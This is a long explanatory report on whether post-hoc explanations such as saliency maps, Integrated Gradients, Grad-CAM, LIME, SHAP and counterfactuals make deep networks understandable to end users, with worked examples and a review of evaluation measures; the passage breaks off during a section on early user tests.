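# Whether post-hoc explanations make deep neural networks explainable to the people who use them

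## What a post-hoc explanation is and how its success is measured

A post-hoc explanation is information about a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate procedure computes after training and adds to the model's output. A doctor might see a brain scan labelled "tumour" beside a copy of the scan with one area highlighted; the highlighted area is the explanation. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops such procedures. Much of its work concerns deep neural networks, which often predict more accurately than simpler models but give users no reasons for their predictions. Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations provide those reasons, partly because they measure different things but call them by the same name.

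### Why a deep network is a black box

A deep neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of arithmetic. In an image classifier, the first layer multiplies the brightness of the pixels by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same to those results, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, trained such a network to sort magnetic resonance images of the brain into "tumour" and "no tumour". It has 13 hidden layers (those between input and output), and each image measures 224 by 224 pixels, so a single prediction starts from 50,176 pixels.

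Anyone with the file for such a network can print out every weight. But image networks commonly have millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "swelling" or "irregular border". A person doing one multiplication per second without sleep would need almost four months to get through ten million, and would end up with a sum above some threshold, which is not a reason for the decision. Herm and colleagues similarly note that the learned model documents the decision and someone could in principle trace it, but in practice no human can. This is why such networks are called "black boxes". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that some models are black boxes because a company owns them and keeps them private. Publishing the weights would solve that problem but would not make the models any less complex.

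People can need reasons for a model's predictions even when the predictions are usually correct. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low, and the model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed this danger.

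One remedy is an interpretable model, one whose structure a person can read as the explanation. The usual example is a small decision tree. It checks whether the patient's blood pressure is above 150, then perhaps whether the patient is over 60, and reaches an answer after a handful of such checks. The path through the checks is the explanation. Lipton's test for this is "simulatability", which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model's size matters more here than its type, because a tree with thousands of branches fails the test and so does a linear formula with thousands of terms. Rudin defines the category more broadly, to include any model whose form obeys a constraint that makes it useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain, such as a risk score that can only rise as blood pressure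 rises.

Developers add a post-hoc explanation to an existing network without changing the network. The main attraction is that they keep the accuracy of the complex model. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the network and may not agree with it. Herm and colleagues call these explanations "XAI augmentations", and other researchers call them "ad-hoc explainers".

The users in this report are end users, who use a model's predictions in their work or life but did not build the model. Herm and colleagues take end users to be domain experts such as physicians. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for explanations, also includes laypeople, such as a driver overseeing a self-driving car. Neither group can do much with an explanation in terms of neurons or gradients, although a developer looking for a bug can. Evidence that an explanation helps developers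 therefore does not show that it helps a radiologist.

### What an explanation can show

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as which features drive its loan decisions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that a person who has to justify one decision needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias may need a global one.

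Explanations also differ in the question they answer. Mohseni and colleagues (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers and described six common types, each named after a question a user might ask. The table applies them to the brain-scan classifier. Herm and colleagues built similar displays for every row except "what if", which they merged with "how to", so the entry in that row is an illustration.

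| Type | The user's question | What the display would contain |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model work in general? | The image areas that matter to the trained network overall, in white |
| Why | Why this prediction? | The areas of this patient's scan that mattered to the prediction, in white |
| Why not | Why not the other answer? | The areas of this scan that did not matter to the prediction, in white |
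| What if | What happens if I change this? | The new prediction after the user darkens a patch of the scan |
| How to | What would have to be different? | An altered scan, for instance with its bright shades adjusted, that gets the opposite prediction |
| What else | Which other cases are like this one? | Similar scans, each with its own prediction |

Three technical forms cover most of these rows. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The "why" display is a saliency map, a feature attribution in which the features are pixels and the scores appear as a heatmap or highlighted area. The "how to" display is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would change the prediction. For a loan, it might read "approved, if your income were 3,000 higher". The "what else" display is an example-based explanation, which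 shows similar cases with their labels or predictions.

In practice, explanations don't always fit the definition of their type. Mohseni and colleagues define a "why not" explanation as an account of the difference between the prediction and the answer the user expected. White patches over the irrelevant parts of a scan provide a narrower explanation than that. Researchers also classify the scope of some types differently. Herm and colleagues class "how to" as global and "what else" as local, while Haag (2026) reverses them in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of user experiments. Both displays start from one patient's scan, so "local" seems more natural for both, but which explanations a finding about "local explanations" covers depends on the classification used.

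### Five things a study can measure

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a text generator trained to write explanations by imitating existing ones. Its explanations may sound right, but nothing guarantees that they are connected to the computation behind the prediction. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the network everywhere could replace it. An explanation can also reproduce nearly all of a model's predictions while citing features the model does not use, so matching the outputs is not enough. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding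 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

*Perceived explainability* is how good users say an explanation is. Herm and colleagues asked participants to imagine being a physician who could not pass the case on. Participants saw the scan, the network's answer, an explanation and a short text on how to read it, then gave a rating on a seven-point scale. Such a rating measures users' impression of an explanation but not whether that impression is right.

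*Understanding*, in the stricter sense, means that a person can predict what the model will do. Simulation tests measure this, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two kinds. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, classifies such tests under "objective understanding" and questionnaires under "subjective understanding". When a paper's abstract reports that explanations improved understanding, it may be referring to either.

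*Reliance* is what users do with a prediction. Overreliance means accepting one that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Users who accept every prediction from an accurate system are only complying with it, even though they will get good results. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, which researchers often measure by questionnaire. A person can report little trust in a system and still accept its predictions.

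*Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that the user gets right. A stricter standard is complementary performance, which Fok and Weld (2023) define in *In Search of Verifiability* as a human and an AI together doing better than either would alone.

An invented case shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a hospital has a tumour classifier that is correct on 90 of 100 scans. Nobody has noticed that its output depends heavily on a small printed label in the corner of the image, because most of the tumour scans in the training data came from one machine that prints it. The explanation method highlights whatever has the sharpest edges, which is usually some structure in the brain that could pass for a tumour. The doctors like these heatmaps and rate them 6 out of 7, but the heatmaps have almost no faithfulness to the network. In a simulation test on scans with the label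 cropped out, the doctors predict "tumour" and the network outputs "no tumour". At work, they accept all 90 correct predictions and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, which is severe overreliance. They are still right on 91 scans, compared with the 80 they would have got right on their own.

If the heatmap is instead faithful and highlights the label, the doctors rate it 2 out of 7 because it makes no medical sense. But they can now predict the network's behaviour fairly well, and they have a very good reason to stop using the network.

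The choice of participants and task also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments in which professionals do their actual job, experiments in which laypeople do a simplified version of it, and tests without people that use a formal score as a proxy for the explanation's quality. The best evidence about doctors comes from studying them as they diagnose patients, but doctors are expensive and busy, which is why much of the literature relies on paid online participants.

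### Control groups and effect sizes

In the invented hospital, the classifier with heatmaps seems to add 11 correct diagnoses per hundred. That figure compares doctors who had a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had no support, so it mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. Separating them requires a third condition, AI-only support, in which doctors see the prediction without an explanation. If doctors in this condition accept 88 of the 90 correct predictions and reject 3 of the 10 wrong ones, they are right on 91 scans, the same number as doctors who also saw heatmaps. The explanation has then added nothing to decision accuracy, and it has increased overreliance, because doctors who see it accept 9 of the 10 wrong predictions instead of 7.

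Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran an experiment with all three conditions. They recruited 300 people online and gave each of them 50 descriptions of individuals. Half of the participants judged whether the person had a high or low income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 participants worked without AI, 50 saw a prediction, and 50 saw a prediction with a short rule that explained it. Each person took part in only one condition, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from explanations into a later round without them. To avoid this carryover, Haag's meta-analysis excludes studies that put the same people through several kinds of support. It also excludes studies in which participants guessed the model's output, so its figures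 measure decision accuracy, not understanding.

Mohseni and colleagues mention an experiment with "placebic" explanations, which contain no information, and suggest using them as a baseline, a stricter control. If a real explanation does no better than a placebic one, its effect on people did not come from its content.

Studies use different tasks and scales, so a meta-analysis needs a common unit. The usual one is the standardised mean difference (SMD): the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals within the groups vary. Take two groups of 50 people. Those with explanations average 74% correct, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points; those with AI-only support average 71%, with a standard deviation of 11. For groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of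 the two squared values:

√((9² + 11²) / 2) = √101 ≈ 10.05

SMD = (74 − 71) / 10.05 ≈ 0.30

Haag uses a version called Hedges' g, which shrinks the result slightly to correct for small samples. The correction is under 1% with 100 people and about 4% with 20. By convention, researchers call an SMD of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Among the 300 participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' study, decision accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.1 would correspond to roughly one extra correct decision in a hundred, and 0.5 to five or six. A weakness of the SMD is that it depends on how much participants vary as well as on how much they improve. If the standard deviation in the two example groups had been 5 points, the same gain of three points would have produced an SMD of 0.6.

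### Three views

The main positions on post-hoc explanations rely on different measures in this list. Herm and colleagues hold that these explanations work, in the sense that adding one to an accurate network makes end users perceive it as more explainable. Rudin holds that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead, because only these give explanations faithful to what the model computes. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decision-making and argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the prediction.

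## How the main methods compute an explanation

Two explanation methods can assign different importance to the same region of a scan, even when both are computed correctly, because they calculate different quantities. The differences can be seen in a network small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose that a network with a single neuron scores brain scans for "tumour" from the brightness of two regions, x1 and x2, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

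f(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 1)

The ReLU, max(0, ·), replaces negative values with zero and is a common non-linear step in image networks. In the scan to be explained, both regions are white, so the score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. A completely black image gets max(0, −1) = 0. The system reports a tumour when the score is at least 1.

The table lists what each method returns for this scan. Pairs of numbers give the value for region 1, then region 2.

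| Method | What it needs from the network | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Derivatives at the input | Where would a tiny change move the score most? | (2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives at many inputs | How does the rise from a baseline score divide among the features, if all change together? | (4/3, 2/3) |
| Grad-CAM | One layer's activations and derivatives | Where in the image are the patterns that support this class? | (1.5, 1.5) |
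| LIME | Predictions only | Which parts matter in a simple model fitted around this input? | Between (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) |
| SHAP | Predictions, plus a way to fill in missing features | How does the rise divide, if features arrive one at a time? | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Counterfactual search | Predictions, and usually derivatives | What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | Lower x1 to just under 0.5 |
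| Similar-case retrieval | Activations, plus the training data | Which known cases does the network represent most similarly? | Depends on the training data |

### Input gradient

In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but very close to any particular image its score is approximately linear. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built a saliency map on this approximation:

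S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at the image I₀

S is the score for one class, and w holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, produces all these numbers in one backward pass. The method then drops their signs and, for a colour image, keeps the largest of the three channels' numbers at each pixel.

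For the example scan, 2x1 + x2 − 1 is positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the gradient is (2, 1). Slightly brightening region 1 raises the score twice as much as brightening region 2 by the same amount.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which people easily misread as contribution. Multiplying each gradient by the region's brightness gives contributions of 2 and 1, which add up to 3, while the score is only 2. The gradient can also be zero. If both regions had a brightness of 0.3, the sum inside the ReLU would be −0.1, so the gradient would be (0, 0) and the map would be blank. This can happen at high scores too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and accounts for the entire score.

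Dropping the signs is a choice that isn't visible in the finished heatmap. A network that computes max(0, 2x1 − x2 + 1) also gives this scan a score of 2 and has the gradient (2, −1). Its map is identical to the first network's, but for this network a bright region 2 is evidence against a tumour.

On real photographs, gradient maps tend to look like static. SmoothGrad, a later variant, averages the gradients over several copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

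### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues fix the vanishing gradient by measuring it along a whole path instead of at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input x. Feature i receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. With a black baseline, both regions have brightness α, so the sum inside the ReLU is 3α − 1. For the first third of the path this sum is negative and the gradient is (0, 0). For the remaining two thirds the gradient is (2, 1). The average gradient over the path is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for region 1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for region 2.

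These add up to 2, exactly the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that Integrated Gradients has it in general. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the result. In the example, the attributions add up to 2.1 with 20 steps and 2.04 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

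The baseline matters much more than the number of steps. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero even if the network's score depends on a dark patch. If the example used the baseline (0, 1) instead, with region 1 black and region 2 white, the baseline's score would still be 0, but the attributions would become (2, 0) and region 2 would drop out of the explanation.

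Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero. For object recognition, they suggest a black image and say that an image of pure noise would also qualify. The choice of baseline can be a bigger problem for tabular data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review of a related family of methods, shows that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary; no person, for example, has a height of zero.

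The straight path is also a choice, which the 2017 paper defends by arguing that no other single path always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements. Each shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies a certain set of axioms, so it supports using the method only if one accepts all of those axioms.

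### Grad-CAM

Maps computed from gradients with respect to pixels show fine detail, but the maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph can look nearly identical. Grad-CAM produces coarser maps that differ between classes.

It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Filters in late layers tend to respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and information about position. For a class with score y, they first give each feature map Aᵏ a weight, the average of the score's gradient over all Z positions in the map:

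αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Then they add up the weighted maps and remove negative values:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In VGG, an image network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a scan of 224 by 224. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which produces Grad-CAM's smooth coloured blobs. Their soft edges come from the enlargement and carry no information about the network.

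If the two regions in the example are two positions in one feature map, with gradients of 2 and 1, the map's weight is 1.5 and the result is (1.5, 1.5). The heatmap shows both regions as equally important, although region 1 counts twice as much.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this problem to the averaging step. The problem can be worse than in the example. If the network computed max(0, 3x1 − 1), region 2 would have no effect, but Grad-CAM would still return (1.5, 1.5). Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each position by its own gradient before adding up the maps, which gives (2, 1) for the original function. They prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raise the class score, provided that the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer (one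 in which every output has a weight for every input). In networks that average each feature map before the final layer, the gradient is the same at every position of a map, so the two methods produce identical heatmaps.

A heatmap depends on the choice of layer and on rescaling, and the user sees neither. Selvaraju and colleagues report that maps from shallower layers distinguish classes less well. Standard practice is to rescale every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so a scan with barely any evidence of a tumour can get as bright a hot spot as one with overwhelming evidence.

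### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the network's behaviour around one input with a model simple enough to read. For an image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
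3. Run the network on every copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are present, using at most K patches. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ lists its patches as present (1) or absent (0), D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The example has only two patches, so four copies cover every possibility. Here "off" means black, to match the baseline used above.

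| Region 1 | Region 2 | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 0 |
| off | off | 0 |

No linear model fits all four rows, because region 2 adds 1 when region 1 is on and nothing when it is off. The weights determine which rows the model fits well, so the coefficients change with σ even though the network and the scan stay the same. With a very small σ, the row with both regions off has almost no weight compared with the others, and the model that fits the remaining three rows has coefficients (2, 1). With a very large σ, all rows have equal weight. Each coefficient is then the average score with the region on minus the average with it off, which gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 for region 1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for region 2. If σ is 1 and D is straight-line distance, the coefficients are about (1.73, 0.73).

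The patches limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no list of present and absent patches can describe what the model detects. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the example, the equal-weight model predicts 1.75 for the original scan, while the network gives 2.

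LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance. An image with 30 patches has over a billion possible copies, so LIME draws a random sample, often of a few thousand. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for monitoring explanations in deployed systems, cites earlier work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which repeated runs on the same prediction gave qualitatively different explanations.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings.

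The LIME table contains every score needed. If region 1 is added first, the score rises from 0 to 1, and adding region 2 then raises it to 2. If region 2 is added first, the score stays at 0, and adding region 1 then raises it to 2. The average increases are (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for region 1 and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for region 2.

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

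The sum runs over all sets S of features other than i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same values and can work from a sample of the sets. This procedure, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with prescribed weights. The weights are infinite for the rows with all features on and all features off, which forces the linear model to match both scores exactly. In the example, this fixes the intercept at 0 and requires φ1 + φ2 = 2. The two middle rows have equal weights, so the regression minimises (1 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)², which again gives (1.5, 0.5).

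Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. They set out three requirements:

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and the starting score add up to the prediction.
- *Missingness*: an absent feature gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy all three.

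But the theorem assumes v(S) is already defined, and a network cannot run on half a scan, so someone has to choose values to replace the unknown features. The worked example used black. Another option is to draw values from a set of background cases, regardless of the known features (marginal Shapley values). A third is to draw only values that plausibly occur together with the known features (conditional Shapley values).

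Suppose both regions are black in half of the background scans and white in the other half. The average score is then 1, so the attributions must sum to 2 − 1 = 1. Marginal Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25), which keeps the three-to-one ratio. Conditional Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because learning that one region is white reveals that the other is too, so whichever region is added first gets all the credit.

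Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this freedom makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three of them, but conditional Shapley values also gave some credit to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model uses a patient's sex could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

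Unlike the other versions, the conditional version avoids running the network on combinations that may never occur, such as scans with one white and one black region, where the network's behaviour may be arbitrary. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but notes that the distribution it requires is typically unknown and must be approximated. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally and then suggest assuming that features are independent, which turns them into marginal values. For a user who wants to know what the network uses, baseline or marginal values seem the better choice, because a feature that the network ignores always gets zero. Conditional values instead show how informative a feature is about the prediction.

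### Why the attributions differ

Without the "−1", the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would all be (2, 1) in the example. The methods differ only in how they divide the subtracted 1 between the two regions.

The constant does not affect the gradient, which measures only how fast the score changes. Integrated Gradients brightens both regions together, and neither has any effect during the first third of the path, so each loses a third of its contribution, which is 2/3 for region 1 and 1/3 for region 2. With Shapley values, the region added first has to make up the whole deficit. Each region comes first in half of the orders and so loses 1/2.

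All three divisions follow from complete knowledge of f, so no further experiment on the network could show which is correct. The same problem arises for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, and Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result is "somewhat subjective". Their practical arguments for Integrated Gradients are that it takes fewer runs of the network and avoids strange mixtures of input and baseline.

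Users may also want to know something the map doesn't show. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "why a husky?" from "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "why a dog?". Most saliency methods address only the first. Suppose the brain-scan network also had a score for "abscess", equal to 2x1 − 0.5. For the example scan that score is 1.5, so "tumour" scores 0.5 higher. The gradient of the difference between the scores is (0, 1). Every method except Grad-CAM ranks region 1 as the most important for the tumour score, but region 1 plays no part in the choice between tumour and abscess, so a doctor using those maps to decide between the two would be looking at the wrong part of the scan.

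### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing credit altogether. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people affected by automated decisions, who may care less about how a model works than about what would have led to a different outcome. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the data stay fixed. Counterfactual search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for an x* that minimises

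λ(f(x*) − y*)² + d(x, x*)

The first term penalises a score far from the target y*, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The search gradually raises λ until the score is close enough to y*. Wachter and colleagues used a standard training algorithm for this, so their version needs derivatives.

The model stops classifying the example scan as a tumour when 2x1 + x2 − 1 falls below 1. If region 2 stays white, this happens when x1 drops below 0.5. If region 1 stays white, x2 would have to drop below 0, which is impossible because 0 is already black. Changing region 2 alone therefore cannot flip the decision, even though every attribution method, including LIME at any width, gave that region a definite share of the credit.

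The smallest change depends on the distance d. With straight-line distance, the nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.6, 0.8), which changes both regions a little. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest point is (0.5, 1), which changes only region 1. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum because people find it easier to take in one large change than many small ones. They also divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data. If region 2 typically varies more than twice as much as region 1, the nearest point becomes (1, 0), which changes only region 2.

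The choice of distance measure changed the counterfactuals for a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction. With straight-line distance, the counterfactual for an exactly average prediction was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Another student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. With the adjusted distance, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.

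In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which exposed bias in the network. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, as Wachter and colleagues point out. Similarly, (0.5, 1) does not show that region 2 was irrelevant.

In images, a counterfactual search over thousands of pixels can easily find a tiny change that flips the prediction without making the image look like a real one of the other class. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals for such data needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

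### Retrieval of similar cases

Example-based explanations can be the simplest to compute. The software stores the activations that each training case produces in one layer of the network, usually a late one. For a new scan, it computes the activations in the same layer, measures their distance to all the stored ones, and displays the training cases with the closest activations.

The layer and the distance measure determine which cases count as similar. Suppose the training data contain scan A, with brightness (1, 0.7), and scan B, with brightness (0.8, 1). B is closer to the example scan in raw brightness, at a distance of 0.2 compared with 0.3 for A. But the network's only neuron gives A a value of 1.7 and B a value of 1.6, so A is closer to the example's value of 2 in the network's representation. Retrieval by raw brightness would return the same cases for any model because it does not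 use the network.

Even with a well-chosen layer, the display shows only resemblance, and the network might have given the same prediction if A had never been in the training data. Influence methods, a separate family, try to estimate how a prediction would change if a training case were left out.

### Adding what to where

Suppose a saliency map highlights the edge of a bright area in a brain scan. The network may have responded to the irregular outline, the brightness or the texture, and the map would look the same in each case. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of user studies on saliency maps, says their basic limitation is that they can show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them.

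Concept-based methods attach names to the highlighted regions. They rely on concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as stripes. In TCAV, an influential method from 2018, users choose the concepts and collect example images for each. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) automates both steps and combines the concepts with a saliency map. It generates descriptions for a class, such as "yellow beak" for a bird, then uses a separate segmentation model to find the matching areas in training images. The vector for a concept is the average activation of the areas that show it minus the average activation of areas that show other concepts.

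To locate the concept in a new image, ConEx uses the same kind of weighted sum as Grad-CAM, with weights from the concept vector in place of the class gradient. It multiplies the resulting map by a second map that estimates how relevant each position was to the class score. Finally, it blanks out the concept's area and records how far the predicted probability falls:

w = (p − p_without) / p

If blanking out the beak lowers the probability of the right species from 0.80 to 0.60, the beak's weight is 0.25. The display can then show the beak's name, its location and the size of its effect.

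The vocabulary is the new hidden choice, because the explanation will leave out anything the network depends on that has no name on the list. ConEx keeps only concepts that occur often in images of the class and that cover the object itself. In the invented hospital, this filter would probably discard the printed label, the one concept the doctors needed to know about. ConEx also provides location maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, it provides only concept vectors.

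### Which methods are in use

Most of the methods above are about ten years old, and several are still the most widely used. Grad-CAM is the usual choice for medical images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of 32 studies, found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of them. Four used Integrated Gradients or plain saliency maps, and two used SHAP. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers photographs of the mouth, 31 of the 47 studies with explanations used Grad-CAM, three used other saliency maps, and two used similar cases as explanations.

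SHAP and LIME are more common for tables and text. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in language technology. Eight had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. SHAP was also the most common method in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), appearing in 17 studies, compared with seven for Grad-CAM. Counterfactuals are less common in healthcare research, but *XAI-Arena* (2026), a study of whether language models can judge explanations, includes the counterfactual method DiCE among five methods it describes as widely used. The plain input gradient is now used mainly as a component of newer methods.

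An explanation method's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, observes that healthcare researchers reuse the same few methods because they are popular, without comparing them systematically. Software makes this reuse easy by supplying a default for every hidden choice. In a 2026 benchmark, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the default settings were a zero baseline and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, 5,000 altered copies for LIME and, for models other than decision trees, 100 background cases for SHAP. A doctor looking at the resulting display could not tell that these settings had been chosen.

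## The case that post-hoc explanations work

On complex data such as medical images, a deep network can predict far more accurately than a model simple enough for people to understand, so replacing it with one could mean missing tumours. If a post-hoc explanation makes users find the network at least as explainable as a simple model, they lose nothing by keeping the network. Herm and colleagues argue that users' impressions also matter in practice, because an accurate system achieves little if its users ignore it, and people are more willing to act on a prediction they can interpret, especially one that contradicts their expectations.

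### Early user tests

The papers that introduced LIME and Grad-CAM in 2016 both reported experiments with people. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues began with two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first relied on author names and header information, which identify the newsgroup but are useless anywhere else. It correctly classified 94.0% of test posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects. The researchers removed many of these clues by hand before training the second classifier, which scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

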